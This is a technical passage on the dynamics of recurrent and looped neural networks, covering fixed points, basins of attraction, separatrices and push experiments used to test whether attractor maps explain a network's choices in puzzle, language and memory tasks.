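Training doesn't have to backpropagate through the steps that found a fixed point, because how the point moves when the weights change depends only on the map near it. For a single unit, the fixed point moves by the direct effect of the change divided by 1 minus the slope. With many units, the direct effect is instead multiplied by the inverse of I − J, where I is the identity matrix and J the Jacobian. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad leave this factor out for their language models. At the tanh unit's attractors, where the slope is 0.166, leaving it out would understate the movement by about 17%. In a small test model, using the full formula lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 but took 2.7 times as long per step.

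They also argue that the factor keeps training away from unstable states, since it grows without limit as the slope approaches 1. But the language models were trained without the factor, so something else must explain why they settle. They may settle because T receives y₀ at every step. When y₀ was only the starting state, 12.4% of tokens converged, compared with 99.7% in the standard design. This result fits Labovich's emphasis on re-reading.

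Despite its name, an Attractor Model can also return an unstable fixed point, because it uses *Anderson acceleration*, which combines several recent states to reach a fixed point in fewer steps. On the single tanh unit, starting from 0.1, the version that combines two states goes to 0.197, −0.0175 and 0.0017, approaching the separatrix at 0, while plain iteration reaches the upper attractor. A solution therefore needs the same stability check as any other fixed point that a search returns.

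With 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model had a lower perplexity on held-out training text (12.09) than Parcae (12.49) or an ordinary transformer of the same size (13.08). A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly better on that text (11.95), but the Attractor Model beat it on two of the other three measures. A version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, but one with 7 million solved only 54.3%, fewer than an earlier looped model of that size.

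After training, the language models did almost as well when the answer was read directly from y₀, without the search. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this *equilibrium internalization*. In these models, the first transformer has mostly determined the prediction before the loop begins. The fixed point influenced training, but a map of its basin would explain little about how the trained model predicts a word.

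Attractor Models use a single informed starting state, so their results don't show whether a prompt has other attractors. The distances measured in the four looped language models don't show this either, because they compare each run only with its own final state. None of these studies traces a separatrix or counts the basins of a looped language model. An easy first test would be to run Huginn, which already starts from a random state, on the same prompt from many starting states and compare the final states. If two final states differ, bisection between their starting states would give a point on the basin boundary. So far, the evidence about competing basins comes from small looped networks that solve puzzles.

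### Several starts for one puzzle

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained such networks so that correct solutions would be attractors that many starting states lead to. They changed an existing method by starting each training run from a random state instead of a fixed one and adding a little noise in each loop. The network gives an answer at regular intervals. After each answer, training adjusts the weights and continues from the current state.

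These changes raised accuracy at 16 loops from 84.8% to 86.4% on hard Sudokus and from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes, counting an answer as correct only if every cell was right. More loops and more starts then helped further:

| Loops | Starting states | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Huang and colleagues explain the gains with four kinds of landscape. A puzzle may have no correct attractor, and then neither more loops nor more starts help. More starts help if correct and wrong attractors sit side by side, or if the correct attractor has a small basin. If the correct attractor has a broad basin, more loops are usually enough. They illustrate the four kinds with runs from 512 random starts on each of 256 Sudokus, projected onto two dimensions. This is close to basin sampling, but they use the runs to describe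 types of landscape, not to estimate each basin's share.

The share of starts that lead to the correct attractor would indicate how much additional starts should help. If the share is 1%, 128 starts include at least one that reaches it about 72% of the time, and if it is 5%, about 99.9% of the time. The network also has to pick the right run without knowing the solution. A majority vote works when the correct answer has the largest share. Another method is to choose the run whose state moves least over its last three loops. This can succeed even when the correct basin is small, provided that runs in wrong basins settle less completely. In the networks trained with random starts and noise, choosing the most settled run did at least as well as voting. In the original network it could do worse, because wrong answers settled too. A settled state is therefore evidence of a correct answer only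 if someone has checked that settling and correctness are correlated in that network.

Some failed runs may have been slow rather than in a wrong basin, so a gain from extra starts doesn't prove that wrong basins caused the failures. On a variant called Sudoku-Lite, accuracy from a single start rose from 90.9% after 64 loops to 96.1% after 1,024, so the extra loops eliminated more than half of the errors without a new start. If the noise stayed on, though, some of those runs may have crossed from a wrong basin to the right one. Separating the two causes would require switching off the noise, running the model from every start until its state stops moving, and then counting the outcomes.

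### Wrong fixed points

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is an earlier looped puzzle network that always begins from the same state. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026), its path on hard Sudokus takes one of four forms. It reaches the solution within a few loops, lingers somewhere for many loops and then jumps to the solution, wanders and oscillates without solving the puzzle, or converges to a fixed point with a wrong answer. The average error over all puzzles falls smoothly with each loop, but the error on a single puzzle usually stays flat and then drops suddenly to zero, which is why Ren and Liu describe the model as guessing.

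A correct answer is also not always a fixed point of this network. When Ren and Liu gave it nearly complete Sudokus, with only one row or one cell missing, its state remained stable on only about 75% of them, and it sometimes found the solution and then changed it. They attribute this to training only on extremely hard puzzles. Adding easier versions to the training data fixed the problem and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

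Researchers started the network on one hard Sudoku from many points on a plane through its state space and recorded how soon each run found the solution. The starting points formed two regions with a clear boundary between them, one around the correct state and one around a misleading state. Runs from the first region reached the solution in one or two loops, while runs from the second stayed near the wrong answer for a long and varying number of loops or never left it.

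This is the nearest thing to a picture of a separatrix in any of these models, but part of the line can't be one. The network has no noise, so a run in the basin of the misleading state could never leave it. Some runs did leave that state, including the normal run on this puzzle, which lingered there before jumping to the solution, so at least those runs were never in its basin. They may have passed a saddle or a slow point, in which case the line separates fast solutions from slow ones. The eigenvalues at the misleading state would help to determine whether they did. The picture also covers only one puzzle and one plane.

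Ren and Liu raised HRM's accuracy to 96.9% by combining the easier training puzzles with two ways of getting more attempts. They gave the network versions of each Sudoku with the digits renamed, and let ten sets of weights from the same training run vote. Both methods change the update map, so the improvement doesn't show that the original map had a correct basin that the state could reach. Disturbing the state directly helped with some puzzles but gave no consistent gain, perhaps because HRM, unlike the Equilibrium Reasoners, was never trained from random states.

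### Oscillation near the right answer

A network can also have the right answer while its state is still moving. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studies this in HRM and in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops looping once its state has nearly stopped changing. Near a correct fixed point, the slowest part of FPRM's motion flips from one side of that point to the other at each loop, and HRM's spirals.

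One slow oscillation can hold up everything that depends on it. Take a network with two numbers that changes by

(u, e) → (−0.95u, 0.5e + u)

On its own, e halves at every step, so it falls from 1 to below 0.01 in seven steps. But if u also starts at 1, it keeps pushing e back and forth, because at every step u flips sign and loses only 5% of its size. It then takes 83 steps before e stays below 0.01 in size.

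Park and Rusch tested whether this happens in the trained networks. They used left eigenvectors of the Jacobian to isolate the oscillating part of a state near the solution, halved or removed that part once, and then let the unaltered network continue. From the Jacobian alone, they accurately predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how many fewer loops the network would need. In FPRM, removing the oscillation made the state settle sooner and left the answer unchanged. This is stronger evidence than a plot of an oscillating path because the intervention changed only the oscillating part.

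Suppressing the oscillation in FPRM throughout the run, including before the answer had stabilised, lowered accuracy. The same kind of motion can therefore help the network find an answer and later delay the state from settling. In response, Park and Rusch designed a network in which a certain kind of rotation of the state doesn't affect the answer. The state can keep rotating after the part that determines the answer has settled, so a test for settling has to ignore the rotation.

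## Checking that the map explains the decision

A map can describe a network's attractors correctly and still give the wrong explanation of its choices. In Ren and Liu's picture of one hard Sudoku, for example, the line between the two regions may partly separate fast solutions from slow ones. An analyst can check for such mistakes in four ways: predict choices on new trials, push the network's state and see which pushes change the choice, compare the map with an explanation that has no attractors, and repeat the analysis on other networks.

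### Predicting choices and errors on new trials

The analyst draws the map from some trials and sets others aside. On the trials set aside, the basin that the state occupies when the input ends should predict the choice. (If a response cue changes the input afterwards, the relevant basins are those of the map with the cue on.)

The prediction has to come from the boundary itself, for example from the sign of Dabholkar and Barak's function ψ. Without noise or later input, running the network forward from the recorded state to see where it settles only replays the rest of the trial, so the prediction would be right whatever the mechanism.

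Error trials need a separate score. If a network answers correctly on 90% of trials, a rule that always predicts the correct answer will match 90% of its choices but none of its errors. The basin should also predict the network's choices on error trials.

*Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* shows that basins can explain errors in one network but not in another. In the first, each memory had its own fixed point, and the network answered wrongly when noise pushed the state into the wrong basin. In the second, all memories shared one basin, so the basin couldn't predict the errors that occurred when noise pushed the state off the correct slow manifold.

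Some wrong predictions don't count against the map, because noise can push a state across the separatrix. For example, the single tanh unit with self-connection 2 might receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step after the input ends. Close to the separatrix, each step doubles the state, so later noise matters less, and the total effect is the same as shifting the starting state by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.029. A state that starts 0.02 from the separatrix then ends up on the other side about 24% of the time, but one that starts 0.1 away does so on fewer than one trial in 3,000. Wrong predictions should therefore cluster near the separatrix. If many occur far from it, either the map puts the separatrix in the wrong place or something other than the basin decides the choice.

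### Pushing the state across the boundary and along it

On ordinary trials, several quantities often change together, so accurate predictions don't show which of them determines the choice. To separate them, the analyst pauses a trial when the input ends, adds a vector to the network's state and lets the network continue. If the map is right, a push across the boundary should change the choice, and a push of the same size along the boundary shouldn't. Because the boundary may curve, the analyst should check that the map places the end of the second push on the original side. A noisy network also needs repeated runs without a push, since noise alone changes some choices.

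The following numbers are invented. They describe a map that predicts choices well but gets the pushes wrong:

| Test (invented data) | Trials | Expected if the map is right | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict choices on correct trials | 900 | Nearly all predicted | 877 predicted |
| Predict choices on error trials | 100 | Nearly all predicted | 88 predicted |
| Repeat without a push | 200 | Few choices change | 4 change |
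| Push across the claimed boundary | 200 | Nearly all choices change | 9 change |
| Equal push along the claimed boundary | 200 | Few choices change | 171 change |

The map predicts 965 of the 1,000 choices, including 88% of the errors. But pushing the network's state across the map's boundary changes barely more choices than noise does, while pushing it along the boundary changes most of them.

The two-unit system used earlier to explain left eigenvectors could produce such a result. Each step turns (a, b) into (1.5a, a + 0.5b), so only the sign of a decides the outcome. But b follows a, so on ordinary trials the two are nearly equal by the time the input ends. An analyst who mistakes b = 0 for the boundary will still predict almost every choice correctly, including the network's errors.

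Pushing the state from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, −0.2) moves it across the claimed boundary, but two steps later it is back on its original side, at (0.45, 0.35). A push of the same size from the same starting point, but parallel to the boundary, moves the state to (−0.2, 0.2). Two steps later it is at (−0.45, −0.35), on the way to the other choice.

The map gives each state's distance to the boundary, so a stricter test is to lengthen the push gradually and check that the choice changes where the map predicts. For comparison, Dabholkar and Barak used pushes aimed at the other attractor. A push along the boundary would add a control that doesn't depend on where the attractors are.

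In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) report perturbations to networks that model a mouse experiment. The mouse receives a left or right cue, remembers it through a delay and responds after a go signal. Each network had 128 units and was trained so that its readout followed the average choice-related activity recorded in the animals' motor cortex.

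For each network, they found the direction in which average activity differed most between left and right trials late in the delay. Many analysts would take this *choice axis* to be the direction that controls the choice. They also found the main directions of the activity that remained after removing the components related to the cue, the choice and the response. Then they pushed the state along each direction they had found, early in the delay.

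In networks trained to keep their activity low, changing the activity along some directions other than the choice axis often changed the choice, even though those directions accounted for little of the variation in activity. A map that used only the choice axis would miss these effects.

How they counted changed trials also affects how to read the results. A trial counted only if the output came close to its normal level for the other choice, so a push that merely disrupted the output didn't count. They tested each direction with pushes of six sizes, forward and backward, at three times, on left and right trials, for 72 combinations. If a single flat boundary separated the choices, a given push could change left choices to right or right choices to left, but not both, so no direction could score above 50%.

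### A rival without attractors

A network can pass both of these tests without having two attractors. Take three units in a chain, where each step multiplies every unit's value by 10 and passes it to the next unit. Only the last unit feeds the readout. To remember a choice of +1 or −1 for two steps, the network starts with 0.01 or −0.01 in the first unit:

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps (answer) | After 3 steps |
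|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle unit | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only attractor is the state where all three units are zero, so there is one basin and no separatrix. Yet the first unit's initial sign predicts every choice. Pushing that unit across zero changes the choice, but pushing the other two at the start does not. An analyst could easily mistake "first unit = 0" for a boundary between two basins.

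The chain also shows why the largest activity can be a poor guide to what drives the output. The last unit accounts for about 99% of the total squared activity, but a push of 0.01 to it at the start is gone by the time the network answers, while the same push to the first unit changes the answer by 1.

Qian and Pehlevan studied this contrast in linear networks that receive a number and must report it after a delay τ, with no constraint on the output at other times. They looked for the networks that minimized a combined penalty on weights and activity, and varied the relative strength λ of the two penalties. When large weights were heavily penalized, the best network held the number in a single persistent mode, like a position on a line attractor. When activity was heavily penalized, the best networks used many modes, and the signal carrying the number grew as it passed through them, reaching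 the readout at the right moment.

The networks found by numerical optimisation also had feedback connections, so they weren't pure chains, but they showed the same separation between large activity and influence on the output. In a pure chain, the best length grew roughly as λ^(−1/4), so reducing the weight penalty λ by a factor of 10,000 would make the chain about ten times longer. Qian and Pehlevan don't expect this exponent to hold for other designs.

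Low activity has a price, which one can read off the example. The signal is 0.01, 0.1 and 1 at successive steps, while a push to the active unit changes the answer by 100, 10 and 1 times its own size. The product is always 1, because the network has to turn a stimulus of 1 into an answer of 1. In their continuous-time networks, this leads to the bound

E_x · E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total squared activity caused by a stimulus of size 1 and E_q is the total squared sensitivity of the answer to pushes. For a delay of 10 time units, reducing E_x to 2 would require E_q to be at least 50.

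Noise therefore disrupts the chain much more than it would a single unit that kept the value 1. If every unit receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each step, including the start and the moment of the answer, the chain gives the wrong sign on about 16% of trials, while the single unit would practically never do so.

The rival mechanism also appears in nonlinear networks. Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks of 80 units to remember +1 or −1. When large weights were strongly penalized, the networks stored the two values at separate stable fixed points. When the penalty strength, λ, fell below a critical value, solutions that relied on stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks instead produced brief trajectories whose activity peaked when the answer was due.

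Ordinary training tends to produce the persistent solution. Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small initial weights finds a single persistent mode in their linear task, provided the recurrent weights are kept from becoming unstable. A strong penalty on activity makes a transient explanation more likely, and comparing it with the persistent one more important.

### Telling an attractor from a transient

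The simplest test is to lengthen the delay. An attractor holds the choice as long as the input stays the same, whereas the chain loses it after three steps. In the mouse model, Qian and Pehlevan withheld the go signal or delayed it by 1.2 seconds. Only networks trained with noise kept stable activity that differed between the choices, as in the recordings from the animals.

Another test is to vary the size of a push and measure the final output. With two attractors, the output jumps from one value to the other when the push reaches a certain size. In the chain, the output changes in proportion to the push. Lowering the first unit from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the output, and lowering it to zero makes the output zero. This test requires the raw output, because a readout of only the sign would hide the difference.

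The effect of a push also depends on when it happens. A small push near an attractor has more time to fade if it comes earlier, but in the chain, an earlier push to the active unit has a larger effect.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, give an even smaller example of the same ambiguity. A network of two connected units starts at (1, 0) and is trained to be at (0, 1) after 10 time units. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random initial weights and found different solutions. Some networks have a stable fixed point near the target. In others, the state follows a limit cycle that passes near the target. In the rest, the state passes through the target and then decays to zero. All of them meet the training requirement at time 10, and they can be distinguished only by what the state does afterwards.

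Finding an attractor doesn't show that it holds the memory. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks in which activity slowed during the delay, which preserved information about the stimulus long enough for the task. If the delay continued, activity converged to a limit cycle. A list of attractors would include this cycle, but during a trial the slow approach to the cycle held the memory.

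The opposite mistake is to assume that behaviour after the trial settles what happened during it. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, networks had to delay their output for a set time. Some used slow points and others a limit cycle, and both kinds produced the required sequence of activity within the trial. Afterwards, the networks with slow points came to rest, while those with a limit cycle repeated the sequence. This difference may not matter for a claim only about how the network times its output within a trial, but it does matter for a claim that the network has settled on a choice.

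The analyst should also fit a model that cannot have two attractors, such as a linear one, and compare how well it and the map predict trials with pushes. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted monkeys' neural activity well using linear models without separate attractors, so accurate predictions on ordinary trials alone would not favour the map over a linear model.

### Other seeds and architectures

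Passing these tests supports an explanation of one network. Claiming that a task leads networks to a certain mechanism requires training more networks on it. If five networks all have the same map, up to about 45% of networks could still have a different one, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 networks, this limit falls to about 10%.

Of the studies described here, Maheswaranathan and Williams's is the largest comparison of fixed points across architectures. They trained all 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, each from 30 random seeds. This gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, including the three-channel flip-flop.

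For every flip-flop network, a graph shows how the saddles connect the memories. Its nodes are the fixed points, and its edges record which fixed points were reached by 100 runs started a small distance from each one. These graphs are the basis for the finding that fixed points vary much less between architectures than the arrangement of activity does.

Similar activity was weak evidence of a similar mechanism. On the context-dependent task, a trained tanh network's activity could correlate better with that of an untrained tanh network than with that of a trained network of rectified linear units. A comparison based on activity alone could therefore match a trained network with one that can't do the task.

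The agreement between fixed points also has limits. The method compares only networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and Williams discarded any network without the most common number. They discarded fewer than 10% of the networks, so the evidence for a common solution is still strong, but the discarded networks are the ones that would show the most variation. The search also counted slow points as fixed points. On the context-dependent task, the arrangement of points along the line attractor depended on the activation function.

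Turner and colleagues found much more variation with identical training settings. They trained 400 plain networks with 20 to 50 units for each of three tasks. One task is a two-choice decision in which a network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger, so it has to remember the size of the first. One network stored that size at slow points and another on limit cycles, with a different cycle for each size. The two performed equally well in the range used for training, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the output of the network with limit cycles began to oscillate.

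In another task, two pulses mark an interval, and the network must produce a third pulse after an equal interval. To compare the networks' solutions, Turner and colleagues ran each network for a long time from many states and merged states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. This reduced each network to a small graph. Of the 400 networks, 93% had one of four kinds of graph.

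One kind of network counts down from the longest interval it has learned and moves to an earlier point in the countdown when the next pulse arrives. If that pulse comes too late, the network answers before the interval has ended, a mistake it never makes on ordinary trials.

Architecture affected how often each kind of solution appeared, but it did not determine which kind a network learned. Some kinds appeared in plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs, but one of the most common kinds in GRUs never appeared in the 400 plain networks.

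These results conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks used by Maheswaranathan and Williams require an informative output at every step, while their own require one only at the end. A flip-flop network has to output all its memories at every step, which leaves little freedom in how it stores them. When Turner and colleagues examined a context-dependent task that also requires output at every step, they too found differences of degree rather than of kind. Their explanation is a conjecture, which could be tested by training networks on the same decision with and without a required output during the delay.

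If they are right, variation is a particular concern for decisions, because many decision tasks require an answer only at the end of a trial. Qian and Pehlevan's list of studies documenting such differences includes work by Pagan and colleagues (2025) on individual variability in flexible decisions, so the question arises for animals as well as networks.

Even the settings of a single training method can change the mechanism a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, networks with a given delay tended to form limit cycles at higher learning rates and slow points at lower ones. During training, one network first formed a line of slow points, which gradually bent into a curve and then became a limit cycle. Two networks can therefore have different mechanisms just because their training stopped at different times.

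If networks trained from different seeds have different maps, that limits the scope of an explanation that passed the push tests in its own network, but doesn't refute it. It's best to report how many networks passed each check, because an average over some networks with two fixed points and others with a cycle may not describe any of them.

### Reward and supervised training

Most of the networks described so far learned from examples of the correct output, but animals learn tasks from rewards. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on a simple two-choice task and a context-dependent one. The networks had 250 rectified linear units and had to answer after a delay.

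The attractors were found by keeping the stimulus on and letting the activity settle. Networks trained with rewards had more quasi-periodic attractors, especially when the evidence was weak, than networks trained on correct outputs (supervised training), which nearly always had stable fixed points. Starting with a wider range of recurrent weights made quasi-periodic attractors much more common after reward training but had little effect after supervised training.

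Kononov and colleagues used the label "quasi-periodic" when the Jacobian for the active units had a leading pair of complex eigenvalues with an absolute value above 1. In that case, the state spirals outwards as long as the same units stay active. Once a unit switches on or off, a different linear map applies, and the state could end on a periodic cycle or become chaotic. The eigenvalues are therefore good evidence that the fixed point is unstable, but weaker evidence that the motion is quasi-periodic. The return test and the Lyapunov exponent would distinguish quasi-periodic, periodic and chaotic motion.

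Their conclusion is that the learning algorithm is a main cause of the difference. But the two methods differed in several respects at once:

| | Reward training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | Adam with a cross-entropy loss |
| Training signal | Rewards for the network's own actions | The correct output at every step |
| What else training fits | An estimate of future reward | Nothing else |
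| Listed settings | Discounting of later rewards; a limit on each change of policy | Learning rate; a limit on gradient size |
| End of training | 95% accuracy | 95% accuracy |

Both PPO and supervised training use gradients, and the usual software computes PPO's updates with Adam. A more important difference may be that the supervised networks had to output "fixation" at every step until the final decision step. If Turner and colleagues' conjecture is right, this requirement should reduce the variety of solutions, whether or not the network learns from rewards.

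The amount of training could also matter. Networks trained to the same accuracy can have received different numbers of updates, and Kononov and colleagues observed that attractors kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. The networks trained with reward may have gone through more of these changes.

The effect of the initial weights suggests another explanation. A random N × N matrix with weights drawn uniformly from −δ to δ has eigenvalues with magnitudes up to about δ√(N/3). If half of the 250 units are active, this limit is about 6.5δ, so a network with δ above roughly 0.15 already tends to have unstable oscillations before training. Reward training may have left more of these oscillations in place. Kononov and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that reward training uses rich initial dynamics while supervised training removes them. Measuring how far each method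 moved the recurrent weights would help decide between the two explanations.

A fairer comparison would train networks with both methods from the same initial weights and on the same trials, saving them at many points during training. It would also include supervised networks whose loss counts only the final decision. If those networks developed quasi-periodic attractors too, requiring a particular output at every step would explain the difference between the methods better than the absence of rewards would.

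### When the second decision attractor appears

Kononov and colleagues also followed the networks during reward training. At first the state space had a single attracting region, and trials with opposite evidence remained mixed. With training, the states reached during the stimulus spread along a surface according to the strength of the evidence. Accuracy stayed near 50% until the decision period had two stable fixed points, one for each choice. At about the same time, two groups of units appeared that responded to opposite evidence.

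This coincidence is to be expected. If the decision period has one attractor and lasts long enough for the network to reach it, every trial ends with the same answer, which is right half the time. With a decision period that long, the network needs two attractors to do better. Having two isn't enough, however, because the network still performs at chance if the evidence doesn't determine which basin the state enters.

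The argument fails if the network answers before it settles. A tanh unit with a self-connection of 0.9 has only one attractor, at 0, but a state that starts at 0.1 is still about 0.059 after five steps, so a readout of its sign would give the right answer. Networks saved at short intervals around the jump in accuracy would show whether the jump or the second attractor came first. If accuracy rose clearly before the second attractor appeared, the networks must at first have used a transient.

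Even if the second attractor appeared exactly when accuracy jumped, that wouldn't show that it caused the jump, because a single change in the weights could produce the attractor, the groups of units and the higher accuracy together. To test this, the analyst can take a network from just after the jump and change its recurrent weights enough to merge the two attractors, leaving the input and output weights alone. An equally large change that preserves both attractors serves as the control. If the attractors are responsible, only the change that merges them should return accuracy to 50%.

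The quasi-periodic attractors need a separate test. Kononov and colleagues believe that the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, but acknowledge that they could be a by-product of learning from rewards. They propose disrupting or stabilising the oscillations in the trained networks. Park and Rusch removed an oscillation from a puzzle network while leaving the rest of its state unchanged, and a similar method might work here. If accuracy on weak evidence stayed the same without the oscillation, the attractor would be a real feature of the network but would not help explain its choices.
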